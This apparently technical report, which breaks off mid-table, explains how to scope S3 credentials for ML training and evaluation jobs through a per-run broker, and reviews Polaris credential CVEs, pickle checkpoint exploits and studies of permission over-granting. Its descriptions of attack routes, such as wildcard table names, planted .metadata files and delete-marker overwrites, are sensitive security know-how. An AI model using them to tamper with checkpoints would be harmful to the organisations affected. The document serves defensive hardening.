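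The company keeps 400 runs with 20 checkpoints each, 8,000 in all. Run ft-041 starts from the last checkpoint of a pretraining run, pt-007, and trains it further on customer-support conversations. It saves a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 2000, and a job named eval-880 then scores the last one. These are the folders involved:

```
runs/pt-007/step-90000/weights/     the base checkpoint
datasets/support-v3/                the dataset
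runs/ft-041/step-2000/weights/      the result
runs/ft-041/step-2000/optim/        optimizer state, for resuming
results/eval-880/                   the evaluation's scores
```

The run saves weights and optimizer state separately so that the evaluation job can read one without the other. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, writes one file per training process by default, so saving weights and optimizer state together would put both in the same files.

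### The permissions each job needs

| Job | Task | Permission | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ft-041 | Load the base model | `s3:GetObject` | `runs/pt-007/step-90000/weights/*` |
| ft-041 | Read the dataset | `s3:GetObject` | `datasets/support-v3/*` |
| ft-041 | Find its latest checkpoint | `s3:ListBucket` | Names under `runs/ft-041/` |
| ft-041 | Resume after a crash | `s3:GetObject` | `runs/ft-041/*` |
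| ft-041 | Save checkpoints | `s3:PutObject` | `runs/ft-041/*` |
| ft-041 | Cancel failed uploads | `s3:AbortMultipartUpload` | `runs/ft-041/*` |
| eval-880 | Load the result | `s3:GetObject` | `runs/ft-041/step-2000/weights/*` |
| eval-880 | Save its scores | `s3:PutObject` | `results/eval-880/*` |

Programs upload large files in parts. According to AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*, `s3:PutObject` covers starting the upload, sending the parts and completing it, but cancelling it requires a separate permission. If the company manages its own encryption key, both jobs also need `kms:Decrypt` and `kms:GenerateDataKey`. A job that uploads in parts needs `kms:Decrypt` even if it only writes.

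To save PyTorch checkpoints directly to S3 with AWS's PyTorch connector, ft-041 needs permission to read from its own folder and list the bucket, as well as write access to the folder. Before each save, PyTorch checks whether the checkpoint already exists, which AWS counts as a read. If the checkpoint doesn't exist, S3 returns "not found" only to callers with permission to list the bucket, and returns "access denied" to others. AWS's *Source code for s3torchconnector.dcp.s3_file_system* shows that the connector treats a file as missing only if it gets "not found", and treats "access denied" as a failure.

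Permission to list only one prefix may not be enough, because a request about a single file contains no list prefix. *Restrict IAM user to a folder*, from the S3-compatible storage vendor Impossible Cloud, notes that a prefix condition denies any request without a prefix. The team should therefore test a save with the narrowed credential before starting a long run.

*Limiting Access for a Training Job*, a guide from Tigris Data, another S3-compatible storage company, gives a looser policy for much the same work. The policy gives the job access to one dataset bucket, a bucket with all the base models and a bucket with all the fine-tuned models. The guide describes the last bucket as write-only, but the policy also allows reading and listing, so a compromised job could copy or overwrite other jobs' models. The policy limits access to a three-hour window and one IP address, but only for the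 fine-tuned models' bucket, so anyone with a leaked key could read every base model from anywhere until the key was replaced.

### From submission to expiry

When an engineer submits ft-041, the launcher checks that she may use pt-007 and the dataset. It then writes a record of what the run may open:

```
run:       ft-041
identity:  service account ft-041, namespace research
read:      runs/pt-007/step-90000/weights/
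           datasets/support-v3/
           runs/ft-041/
write:     runs/ft-041/
status:    active
ends:      48 hours after launch
```

The scheduler starts the job, and the job's storage library sends the broker the cluster's signed statement of the job's identity, but no path. The broker checks the signature, finds the record for that identity and confirms that the run is active. After these checks pass, it builds a session policy from the recorded paths, assumes the storage role and returns a credential that lasts an hour.

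The order of these steps matters. *CVE-2026-42809* describes a flaw in Apache Polaris, an open-source catalogue that issues temporary storage credentials for data tables. Polaris issued credentials before validating the requested location, so a user who could create a table could get credentials for any storage open to the catalogue's role. The broker for ft-041 avoids this by taking paths only from its own records.

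The names in those records can still be dangerous. Apache Polaris' *CVE-2026-42810* reports that users could put asterisks in table names, which AWS then interpreted as wildcards. In tests on version 1.4.0, a user without access to a table named `foo.t1` created one named `*.*`. The credential for the new table could list, read, create and delete files in the old one, which credentials for tables with ordinary names could not do. Apache Polaris' *CVE-2026-42811* describes a similar flaw on Google Cloud, where a crafted name bypassed the path condition and gave access to the whole bucket. Version 1.4.1 is the first version unaffected by any of the three flaws. The launcher can prevent both problems by accepting only names in a strict format, such as two letters, a hyphen and some digits.

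Run ft-041 takes 30 hours, so its storage library requests 40 credentials, one every 45 minutes. This schedule leaves 15 minutes to spare if the broker fails. The broker rereads the record at each renewal, so the security team can cut the run off by changing its status to "stopped".

When the run finishes, the launcher closes the record, and the last credential expires at most an hour later. The end time is there in case the launcher crashes and leaves the record open. The evaluation job, eval-880, has its own record, with one folder to read and one to write. If ft-041 had saved only an adapter, a small set of changes to the base model's weights, eval-880 would need to read the base checkpoint too.

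### How many checkpoints each job can read

Suppose the company has eight teams with 50 runs each, and pt-007 belongs to a different team from ft-041. By the end of the run, each design gives the two jobs this much read access:

| Design | Checkpoints ft-041 can read | Checkpoints eval-880 can read |
|---|---|---|
| One shared role | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| One bucket per team | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| One prefix per run | 40 | 20 |
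| One named checkpoint | 21 | 1 |

With team buckets, ft-041 needs access to its own team's bucket and the pretraining team's. With run prefixes, it needs access to two run folders. The last design grants access to the specific base checkpoint but still lets ft-041 read all of its own folder, because nobody knows in advance which checkpoint it will need after a crash.

Moving from team buckets to run prefixes cuts both counts by a factor of 50. Naming a single checkpoint cuts the evaluation job's count by another factor of 20, but the security gain is probably smaller, because the last few checkpoints of a run are often nearly interchangeable and a thief who has one gains little from the others. One prefix per run is a sensible default, and naming the checkpoint is worthwhile if the broker already writes a policy for each job.

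The counts also don't reflect how much each item is worth. Every design lets ft-041 read the most valuable item, the base checkpoint, which could be worth more than the other 7,999 combined.

### A missing slash

Suppose an administrator writes the rule for ft-041 as `runs/ft-041*`. The launcher later switches to four-digit run numbers, and run 412 becomes ft-0412. That name also begins with `ft-041`, so the rule lets ft-041 read run 412's checkpoints. The rule matches every run from ft-0410 to ft-0419, which could add 200 checkpoints to the 20 the administrator intended. The trailing slash in `runs/ft-041/*` prevents this.

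The same mistake can happen inside a run. A rule for `step-200*` covers step 200 but also step 2000.

The blog post *S3 prefixes are not directories* describes a search for version `v1` of some files that also returned `v10` and `v11`. Similarly, a clean-up script that deletes everything listed under `runs/ft-041` would also delete `ft-0412`, if its credential allowed that. AWS writes the scope of an access grant as `prefix*` in its instructions, so an administrator who follows that pattern literally will leave out the trailing slash that would prevent this.

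The team can catch such errors by testing each credential before the job starts:

| Credential | Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| ft-041 | List `runs/ft-041/` | List `runs/` |
| ft-041 | Read from `runs/pt-007/step-90000/weights/` | Read from `runs/pt-007/step-80000/weights/` |
| ft-041 | Read from `runs/ft-041/step-100/` | Read from `runs/ft-0412/step-100/` |
| ft-041 | Write to `runs/ft-041/` | Write to `runs/pt-007/` |
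| eval-880 | Read from `runs/ft-041/step-2000/weights/` | Read from `runs/ft-041/step-200/weights/` |
| eval-880 | Write to `results/eval-880/` | Write to `runs/ft-041/` |

The reads that must fail should target files that exist, because an "access denied" error for a missing file doesn't prove that the rule works. The team can keep a small dummy file in each forbidden folder for these tests.

### Why writing needs its own limits

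An attacker with read access can steal a checkpoint, but one with write access may be able to take over the next job that loads it. Many checkpoints contain data in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run arbitrary code when a program loads it.

Managed tiered checkpointing, a feature of AWS's HyperPod service for large training clusters, keeps frequent checkpoints in the machines' memory and periodically saves some to an S3 bucket, according to *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025). AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns that the bucket becomes part of the cluster's trust boundary, because anyone who can write to it could plant a pickle file that runs code on the cluster. AWS advises restricting the bucket to users and roles associated with that cluster. This blocks outsiders,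 but one compromised run could still tamper with another run's checkpoints.

Other PyTorch jobs face the same risk. In version 2.7, PyTorch loads the tensors in a sharded checkpoint with `weights_only=True`, a restricted mode meant to block harmful pickle instructions. But it loads the `.metadata` file, which records where each tensor is, with the ordinary pickle loader. An attacker who can replace that file can therefore insert harmful instructions without changing the weights.

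The restricted mode has had flaws too. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reports that before PyTorch 2.10.0, a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory in this mode and potentially run code. Other files in the folder can also be dangerous. NVD's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the training code of Hugging Face's Transformers library. With PyTorch versions below 2.6, the library loaded a checkpoint's random-number state without effective protection, so a malicious `rng_state.pth` could run code.

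A credential's reach therefore understates what an attacker can do with it. Suppose jobs *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on unsafely load files that the holder of credential *c* can write. The attacker can run code in those jobs and use their credentials as well, so the effective reach is

R′(*c*) = R(*c*) ∪ R′(*d*₁) ∪ R′(*d*₂) ∪ …

In the narrow design, ft-041 can write only to its own folder, and only eval-880 loads files from there. Taking over eval-880 would give the attacker access to one more results folder. But if an engineer opens ft-041's checkpoint using a credential that can read all 8,000 checkpoints, the attacker's code can read them all too.

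Storing weights in safetensors, a format that holds tensors and no executable instructions, removes much of this risk. The team would still need to replace or check any pickle files stored beside the weights.

### Write-once rules

Run ft-041 has to add checkpoints but should rarely replace one. S3's write permission allows both, so the bucket's owner needs another rule to limit overwriting. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024) announced bucket policies that can require uploads to check for an existing object. The job adds an `If-None-Match` header to its request, and S3 refuses the upload if the name is already in use.

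The first sample policy in AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* allows uploads that include the header. But if the job's role already has unconditional write permission, the job can still upload without the header. The team should instead explicitly deny uploads that lack it, and exempt the calls that start a multipart upload or send its parts, because those calls can't include the header.

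A job that can delete objects can easily defeat a write-once rule. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains that S3 checks only the current version of an object. In a bucket with versioning, an ordinary deletion adds a delete marker, and S3 then accepts a new upload under the same name. Hostile code could therefore replace a shard with its own in two requests.

The rule can also interfere with restarts. If ft-041 crashes halfway through saving step 1200 and resumes from step 1100, it will reach step 1200 again and S3 will block it from replacing the shards already there. Adding an attempt number to the folder name avoids this.

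AWS's connector doesn't fit these rules well. At the end of a save, PyTorch writes `.metadata.tmp` and renames it to `.metadata`. The connector imitates the rename by copying the file and deleting the original. But AWS says copying into a bucket or prefix fails under an enforced write-once rule. The deletion needs `s3:DeleteObject`, which the permissions listed for ft-041 don't include. Without that permission, the connector tries three times and then reports an error, even though it has already created the final file.

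A practical compromise is to let ft-041 delete only files named `.metadata.tmp` in its own folder, and to use versioning instead of write-once. A team willing to modify the connector could have it upload `.metadata` directly as the last step and send the header with every upload. S3 doesn't make an object available until its upload is complete, so the rename isn't necessary. The job would then not need to copy or delete anything.

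### Versions and deletion

Without `s3:DeleteObjectVersion`, which neither job needs, hostile code in ft-041 can replace a checkpoint in a versioned bucket but can't destroy the earlier copy. S3 Access Grants includes that permission in write grants, according to AWS's *Accessing S3 data using credentials vended by S3 Access Grants*, so teams that use it should leave the permission out of the location's role.

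Versioning helps with recovery, but an ordinary read returns the newest copy, even if someone has tampered with it. When ft-041 finishes, the launcher could record a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) for each `.metadata` file. The evaluation job could then check the hash before loading the file, which takes almost no time. This catches later changes but not a file that was already malicious when ft-041 saved it.

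AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a stronger protection for checkpoints the company must not lose. In governance mode, only users with a special permission can delete a locked version before its retention period ends. In compliance mode, nobody can delete it without closing the whole AWS account. Governance mode is usually the better choice for training. If each of ft-041's 20 checkpoints takes 980 GB, locking them all in compliance mode by mistake would leave the company paying to store 19.6 TB until the lock expired. In either mode, a job can still add a newer version of a locked checkpoint, so the evaluation job needs to check which version it loads.

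The company can delete old checkpoints without giving training jobs permission to delete them. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* describes lifecycle rules, which make S3 remove current or older versions automatically. If S3 keeps replaced and deleted versions for seven days, the team has a week to notice sabotage and restore the files. A shorter period lowers storage costs but leaves less time for recovery. AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects* advises controlling who can add these rules, since an attacker could use one to delete checkpoints.

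A bucket's owner can also refuse deletions that lack an `If-Match` header, as AWS's *Enforce conditional deletes on Amazon S3 buckets* explains. The header contains an identifier for the version the program expects to delete. Requiring it can stop a clean-up script from deleting a file that another job has just replaced. The requirement does little against hostile code, which can look up the current identifier if it can read the file.

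### Jobs that need many checkpoints

Narrow scopes suit ft-041 because the launcher knows what it needs. Some research jobs need more checkpoints, or can't say in advance which ones.

An evaluation sweep might score the last checkpoint of all 400 runs. A session policy has room for only about 30 paths, so a team in a hurry may give the sweep access to `runs/*`, which contains all 8,000 checkpoints. The sweep would load files from every run, and malicious code in any one pickle file could read all the other checkpoints. The team should split the sweep into 400 jobs, each with access to one checkpoint, and give the coordinating job only the scores. Each model has to load separately anyway, so the extra work is mostly scheduling. The 400 credential requests are well within AWS's default quota if the launcher spreads them over a few seconds. If the sweep instead follows ft-041's progress through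 its 20 checkpoints, read access to that run's folder is reasonable.

Model merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. A merge of five checkpoints has to read all five, so the job could reasonably get read access to those five folders and write access to a new one. Researchers who want to try many combinations could list 20 checkpoints in the job's record, which is far fewer than the 1,000 in a team bucket. A compromised merge job would expose every model on the list. Merge jobs don't need internet access once the software is installed, so the team can block it.

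Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If both models run in the same job, that job needs to read the teacher's checkpoint. The company could instead run the teacher as a separate service with its own identity, so the student's job receives the teacher's outputs but can't read the teacher's weights.

Whether this is practical may depend on the amount of data. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the teacher's full output takes 256 KB for each token of training text, or 256 TB for a billion tokens. Sending only the 100 most likely tokens, at six bytes each, reduces the total to 600 GB. Hostile code in the student's job could still query the teacher and try to copy its behaviour, but it wouldn't get the weights, and the service could limit and log its requests.

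Debugging is the hardest case to scope. An engineer investigating a sudden jump in ft-041's training error may need the checkpoints from just before and after the jump, then the base model, and then another run that used the same data. She could start with a few hours of read-only access to ft-041's folder and the base checkpoint. If she needs access to another run, she can request it by name and have a colleague approve it, much as Anthropic does for staff who need weights.

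Waiting for approval may be too slow if a large run stalls at night, so the team can keep an emergency role with read access to all runs and alert the security staff whenever someone uses it. But engineers shouldn't use that role to load checkpoints from a run they suspect is compromised, because code in a malicious pickle file could then read every run. They should copy the suspect files to an isolated machine with no other storage credentials and open them there.

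## What operators and studies report about limits, failures and upkeep

The broker in the ft-041 worked example served only one run. Data platforms use the same kind of broker for large numbers of tables, and their operators' bug reports describe problems that the example can't reveal. A bug report proves that a failure can happen, but not how often. Studies of administrators cover more cases, though mostly on web servers and databases. None of this work observed a training cluster, so the figures below for renewals and outages are calculations.

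### Credentials for one table at a time

Apache Polaris, the open-source catalogue with the wildcard flaw, works much like the broker in the worked example. When a query engine needs a table on AWS, Polaris assumes a storage role with a session policy for that table's files and gives the engine the resulting credential.

Long paths can make a session policy too large for AWS to accept. In *Polaris fails to create a Table* (GitHub issue 3243), pingtimeout described a benchmark with 14 nested namespaces (groups of tables), each with a 32-character name. After compression, the session policy took up 118% of the space AWS allows, so AWS refused the request and Polaris couldn't create the table. Without white space, the policy has about 2,020 characters, just within the separate 2,048-character limit on its text.

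The path is about 500 characters long, and the policy repeats it three times, for writing, listing and reading. Pingtimeout suggested merging the read and write statements. That would shorten the text by almost 30% but probably save less space after compression, because repeated text compresses well. The other suggestions were a clearer error message and a length check when a user creates a namespace, so that the failure comes earlier. In December 2025 the issue still had no assignee or linked fix.

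Polaris can also attach session tags to its credentials, and long namespace names in those tags can cause the same error. A later release, version 1.4.0, lets the operator choose which tags to include. Leaving tags out doesn't shorten the policy, and Polaris didn't yet support session tags when pingtimeout reported the failure.

Vault, HashiCorp's product for storing and issuing secrets, runs into the same limit. HashiCorp's *When generating AWS secrets in Vault the following error was returned* advises storing the policy in AWS and passing only its ARN. But AWS allows 1,500 of these policies per account by default and 10,000 at most, so a company that stores a separate policy for each training run, starts 200 runs a day and deletes nothing would reach the default limit in about a week.

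Deep paths are unlikely to cause a training team trouble, since `checkpoints/run-041/step-12000/` has only 31 characters. A job that needs many checkpoints is more likely to reach the limit. The launcher should build the policy and check its length when an engineer submits the job. Otherwise the job may wait hours for its machines and then fail to get a credential.

### Storage that imitates S3

Some clusters use storage from other vendors that copies S3's interface. Session policies may not work there as they do on AWS.

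In issue 3440, the GitHub user netapp-acheng reported that Polaris couldn't create tables on one such platform. Polaris had added permissions for AWS's encryption-key service to the session policy, although the user hadn't configured any keys. The platform didn't recognise one of those permissions and rejected the policy.

An error like this is annoying but safe. It would be worse if the storage accepted a policy and enforced only part of it. Apache Ozone's *AWS STS Design for Ozone S3* describes an S3-compatible store that rejects some unsupported uses of session policies and silently ignores others. One reason for ignoring some is that an outside team sends S3 actions that Ozone doesn't support, and the team can't change its requests. Ignoring an unknown action in an "allow" statement is harmless because the job doesn't get that permission. But if a store ignored a condition or a "deny"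 statement, the job would get more access than the policy's author intended, without any error. The tests in the worked example, especially the requests that must fail, are therefore more important on these platforms than on AWS.

Sometimes the broker and the storage don't fully work together. The storage company Everpure says Polaris always uses AWS's AssumeRole method, so it can't use the token service on Everpure's FlashBlade system, and clients have to use static credentials. A training team should check that its storage supports the broker before designing around narrow credentials, or it may have to use permanent keys.

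### How many requests a large run makes

A training run starts on every machine at once, unlike table queries, which start at different times. A run on 4,096 nodes with eight processes each has 32,768 processes. Each credential lasts an hour, and AWS's default quota is 600 AssumeRole requests per second.

| One credential per | Requests after a restart | Minimum time at the quota | Requests in 30 days |
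|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 32,768 | 55 seconds | 23.6 million |
| Node | 4,096 | 7 seconds | 2.9 million |
| Run | 1 | Under a second | 720 |

The last column assumes each credential lasts its full hour. Renewing every 45 minutes, as ft-041 did, raises the count for a single credential from 720 to 960.

If each process drives one GPU and none can start until all have credentials, a 55-second wait wastes about 500 GPU-hours and a seven-second wait about 62. The real loss may be smaller, because the processes can do other start-up work while they wait.

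Even with one credential per process, the average load is only about nine requests per second. But after a restart, all the credentials expire together, so every process tries to renew at the same time each hour. The team can reduce this peak to about 55 requests per second by having each process renew at a random time within a ten-minute window.

If every refused process retried once a second, the run would send about 900,000 requests to get its 32,768 credentials. Processes should wait longer after each refusal, with some randomness added to the wait.

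Other calls count against the same quota, including `GetCallerIdentity`, which scripts often use to check which role they have. If all 32,768 processes also made that call at launch, the minimum wait would double to about 109 seconds. When a broker assumes a role in another account, AWS counts the request only against the broker's account. A company with several large clusters could therefore give each cluster a broker in a separate account with its own quota. It can also ask AWS for a higher limit.

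Giving each node its own credential doesn't narrow access further, because every node in a run normally needs the same checkpoints. It does help with investigations, since the broker can put the node's name in the session name. One credential per node is practical if the team spreads out the renewals, but one per process adds many requests for little benefit.

### Caching credentials

A broker can store a run's credential and give the same one to every node. *Building the Palmetto API* (2026) describes a similar design for Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on clusters. The system caches recent answers and returns a stored one if it is still fresh enough. When several users request the same information at once, it generates one answer and shares it.

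With a credential broker, the first node's request after a restart would trigger a call to AWS, and the other 4,095 nodes would wait for the result. The broker would still have to answer 4,096 requests, but only one call would count towards the AWS quota.

Caching credentials takes more care than caching information about a cluster. The broker has to check that the run is still active before it returns a stored credential, or a compromised run could keep getting credentials after the security team has stopped it. The broker also has to replace credentials well before they expire. The cache must identify each entry by run as well as by path, so that one run never gets another's credential.

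More detailed logs can make a credential cache less useful. The contributor obelix74 added tags, off by default, to the credentials that Polaris issues on AWS, recording details such as the user, catalogue and table. According to obelix74's *feat: Add AWS STS Session Tags support for credential vending* (2025), investigators previously had no way to connect an S3 log entry to the catalogue operation behind it. With the tags on, Polaris caches credentials separately for each user, so two users who open the same table no longer share a cached credential.

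For training, a tag with the run's name gives useful logs and still lets all the run's nodes share a credential. A tag with the node's name would require 4,096 credentials, one per node. If the broker put a different identifier in every request's tags, it could not reuse any credentials.

### What happens when the broker fails

If the broker goes down, running jobs keep their access until their credentials expire. Let *L* be a credential's lifetime and *r* the time between renewals. In the worst case, the broker fails just before a renewal, and the job has *L* − *r* of access left. The table shows how this remaining time depends on the team's settings.

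| Lifetime | Renewal interval | Renewals in 30 days | Time left in the worst case | Longest access after the broker stops renewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 4,320 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 45 minutes | 960 | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1,440 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 120 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

A longer credential lifetime helps a run survive an outage, but it also gives a thief more time to use a stolen credential. Renewing earlier is a better first step. Renewing after 30 minutes instead of 45 doubles the worst-case margin without extending the credential's lifetime. A broker that relies on role chaining can't use the 12-hour lifetime.

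GPUs keep running for a while after a storage credential expires. If a job keeps its training data on local disks, the error may not appear until it tries to save a checkpoint. A job that streams data from the same bucket will run out of data sooner.

If the large run saves every 30 minutes and the program exits when a save fails, the run loses half an hour of work on 32,768 GPUs, about 16,400 GPU-hours, and can't restart until the broker is working again. A better program would keep the checkpoint on local disks, continue training and upload the files later. It would then lose work only if a machine holding part of the checkpoint also failed.

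An agent on each node can also help by caching the current credential, so that a process that crashes during the outage can restart without contacting the broker. The agent can't extend the credential's life, though, and new jobs will have nothing cached.

The team will also be tempted to attach the old shared role to keep work going. It should decide in advance who may do this and for how long. Setting up automatic expiry beforehand is worthwhile, because people can easily forget to remove the emergency access once the broker is working again.

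### Why permissions widen

Administrators often grant too much access when they fix a refused request. The main study of this is Xu and colleagues' *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017). It covered 486 real cases, according to Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues in *From Paranoia to Compliance*. Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that the cases came from online forums and mailing lists, and that the fix granted too much access in 38.1% of them.

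Xu and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to administrators who changed settings until an error went away, often because the error message didn't explain the cause. The same could happen with S3, where a job may get "access denied" because it lacks permission to read the object, list the prefix or use the encryption key, or because the object doesn't exist. An engineer who can't tell which cause applies may allow every action on the whole bucket, and the job will probably work.

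In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou point out that users report refused requests but rarely report having too much access. They also describe a forum question about the Apache web server where the most popular answer was to turn off the server's access control entirely.

Forum cases probably overstate how often administrators make these mistakes, because people tend to post the problems they can't solve themselves. They also come from many kinds of software, so the explanation is more likely to apply to cloud storage policies than the 38.1% figure is. Busch and colleagues found that access control was still among the hardest subjects in 316 more recent Stack Exchange posts about securing systems, although they caution against treating their counts as statistics.

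Better error messages can help administrators diagnose access problems faster and fix them more securely. In five widely used server programs, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where the code refuses access produced no log message under default settings. Shen and colleagues built a tool that adds the missing messages and puts more detail into existing ones, then gave 32 administrators six real problems to solve. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also helped them find the causes 64.2% faster on average.

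Multiview tries changes to the settings in a copy of the system, then reports several ways to allow the request and what else each would permit. In a test with five problems and 20 participants, nine of them graduate students, it cut the share of insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0%. In a separate test, it diagnosed only 89 of 112 real cases. Both experiments were small, but the improvements were large enough to take seriously.

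A storage broker can apply the same idea with little extra work, because it wrote the policy and already has the list of what the job may open. When ft-041 fails to read a file, the launcher could compare the request with the run's record and report that `runs/pt-008/step-70000/weights/` isn't on the list. The engineer can then ask for access to that one folder, rather than the whole bucket, as she might if she saw only "access denied".

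### Removing permissions that nobody uses

A team can also compare each identity's permissions with its activity and remove those it doesn't use. AWS has a tool that drafts a policy from a role's logged activity, and Netflix's open-source program Repokid removes unused permissions from AWS roles. Narrowing access to particular checkpoints this way requires logs of which checkpoints a job opened. AWS's CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual S3 objects unless an administrator turns this on.

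Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022), in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning*, treated the task as an optimisation problem. For each user *u*, let *P*(*u*) be the datastores the user may open, *H*(*u*) those the user has opened in the past and *N*(*u*) those the new policy allows. The new policy must satisfy

*H*(*u*) ⊆ *N*(*u*) ⊆ *P*(*u*)

so it keeps all past access and never adds any. The program tries to minimise the unused permissions, which are the datastores in *N*(*u*) but not in *H*(*u*).

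Kazdagli and colleagues' program puts users into a limited number of groups and chooses the datastores for each group. It tries to put people with similar jobs together, which it infers from their past activity. The new policy narrows the old one just as an AWS session policy narrows a role. Setting *N*(*u*) equal to *H*(*u*) would remove every unused permission at once, but each user would then have a separate policy, and Kazdagli and colleagues argue that administrators couldn't keep these up to date.

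A test of the program used data from eight companies, each with 13 to 150 users and 56 to 600 datastores. The companies' policies permitted 1.4 to 29.9 times as many connections as the logs showed in use. For most of the companies, a few groups were enough to remove all unused permissions, but the largest company needed 50. In 280 artificial datasets based on the real ones, the program removed all unused permissions in 46.7% of cases, with 20 groups and a 15-minute limit.

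Kazdagli and colleagues also simulated an attacker who takes over one to three random accounts. At the company with the most users, the new policy reduced the number of exposed datastores by 86% to 88%. At the smallest company, the reduction was only 8% to 22%, because some users there legitimately needed many datastores. Removing unused permissions does little to limit exposure from an account that uses most of the data, such as a shared research role that runs every job.

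The method is also too coarse for a typical checkpoint store. It treats a datastore as a single unit because the researchers found that analysing individual folders would take too much computation. If a company keeps 8,000 checkpoints in one bucket, a user who opened one of them would keep access to them all.

The experiments measured how many permissions the program removed, but not how many legitimate requests the new policies later blocked. This gap matters a lot for training because each run needs new folders. A policy learned from run ft-041 would allow `runs/ft-041/`, but the next run has to write to `runs/ft-042/` and may start from a different base model.

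A policy based on access logs can omit permissions that a run rarely needs, even when the paths stay the same. If ft-041 never crashed, its logs may contain no reads of its own checkpoints. A policy based on those logs would let the next run save checkpoints but not load them, and the team would find out only after a crash. The logs might also contain no cancelled uploads or returns to an earlier checkpoint.

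Teams can still base permissions on past runs if they separate actions from paths. Logs from many runs, including some that crashed, can show which actions a fine-tuning job needs. The launcher can then fill in the paths from the new run's record. An engineer should review the resulting permissions, because logs also include any unnecessary or hostile access, and a tool that allows all past access would allow that too.

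### The broker as a target

Whether a broker is safer than a shared role depends on whether an attacker is more likely to take over the broker or at least one job. As an invented example, suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a year, and each independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of running hostile code. With a shared role, the chance that at least one job exposes the whole store is about 9.5% a year. If the broker's annual risk of takeover is lower than that, using it makes the company less likely to lose everything at once. One small service should be easier to protect than 1,000 varied jobs.

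An attacker may not need to take over the broker, though. The Polaris flaws let users who could create tables obtain overly broad credentials while the service kept running normally. Apache Polaris notes that its Google Cloud test used an account with broad privileges in the catalogue, and that nobody had yet tried the attack there with a more limited account.

In the Google Cloud case, the broad credential still worked only within the configured bucket. That is a good reason to keep the flagship model in a separate bucket, with a storage role that the ordinary broker can't assume. The company could run a second broker for the flagship, or have staff approve each request. Snowflake's *What's New in Apache Polaris 1.4* describes support for a similar separation, with different AWS identities and encryption keys for different catalogues, so one storage role no longer has to cover them all.

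Teams should also check the storage role's trust policy. The sample in Apache Polaris' *Configuring S3 Storage* lets only the Polaris server's role assume the storage role, and requires an external ID, a value that the caller must include in its request. The external ID is useful when another company hosts the broker. Without it, another customer of that host might enter the name of the team's role and trick the broker into using it. The sample trust policy in obelix74's code change instead names the whole AWS account, so teams should copy the Polaris documentation's sample.

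Somebody also has to keep the broker up to date. Polaris 1.4.1, released on 1 May 2026, fixed the credential flaws, but its release notes list the changes under plain descriptions such as "Improve storage uri handling in S3 + GCS" (Apache Polaris, 2026). An operator who read only those notes could easily have put off the update, so the team needs to follow the project's security advisories as well.

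Running a custom credential broker may be too much work for a small team. With S3 Access Grants and EKS Pod Identity, AWS does most of the broker's work and is responsible for keeping the service running and fixing its flaws. The team still has to write the grants and limit who can change them, but it doesn't have to keep its own service available throughout a 30-day run. A custom broker makes more sense for a company that has engineers on call to repair it and either trains on several clouds or needs rules the AWS services can't express.

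## What tests and surveys of machine-learning platforms found about default access

Narrowing credentials is worth the upkeep only if jobs would otherwise have far more access than they need, as they do under the default settings of several popular machine-learning platforms. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many companies change those settings. Security tests show what a default role allowed in one account on one date, but not how many customers still use that role. Surveys cover more companies but rarely separate training jobs from everything else.

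### One execution role for everything

SageMaker AI runs each job under an execution role, which determines what the job can read and write in S3. According to AWS's *Permissions management*, part of a guide for SageMaker administrators, the execution role is often the broadest role a company has, because many customers use the same one for training, data processing and model hosting.

AWS says one role is an easy way to get started, and SageMaker's defaults also make it easy to keep using that role. An administrator who creates a SageMaker domain (a shared workspace for a group of users) gives it an execution role, and any user whose profile doesn't specify another role gets the same one. When that user starts a training job from a notebook, the job gets the notebook's role. An engineer can therefore launch the benchmark job from the opening example, with access to every checkpoint, without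 choosing a role.

AWS recommends a shared role for each team, or a role for each user where access has to be tighter, though it warns that user roles count towards service limits. A team can also create a role just for training and specify it when launching a job. With team roles, a typical job in the worked example could read 1,000 checkpoints instead of 8,000. The guide doesn't suggest separate identities for each run.

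AWS is in a good position to know what its customers do, so its reference to "many customers" deserves some weight, but it gives no figure. AWS now marks the guide as a historical reference, and the practice may have become less common since.

New users still start with a single role, though. *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI*, from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, describes a procedure that creates one role for the domain, the user's profile and any shared workspaces. In June 2026 AWS cut quick setup from over two minutes to under 20 seconds, according to *Amazon SageMaker Studio now sets up in seconds with model customization ready* (2026). Quick setup now also attaches a policy for fine-tuning, evaluating and deploying models, so users don't have to configure roles themselves. Someone who finishes in 20 seconds has probably not considered which buckets the role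 should be able to access.

### What hostile code could reach in three tests

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (May 2025) examined roles that AWS services create automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested Google Cloud's machine-learning platform, Vertex AI, twice. *ModeLeak* (November 2024) covered training jobs and deployed models, and *Double Agents* (March 2026) covered AI agents. In all three tests, the researchers ran their own hostile code on the platform and checked what the platform's default identity could access.

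| Test | Where the code ran | Identity it obtained | Storage it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aqua Security, 2025 | A model imported into SageMaker | The default execution role | Read and write access to every bucket in the account |
| Unit 42, 2024 | A custom training job on Vertex AI | The Custom Code Service Agent | Read and write access to every bucket in the project |
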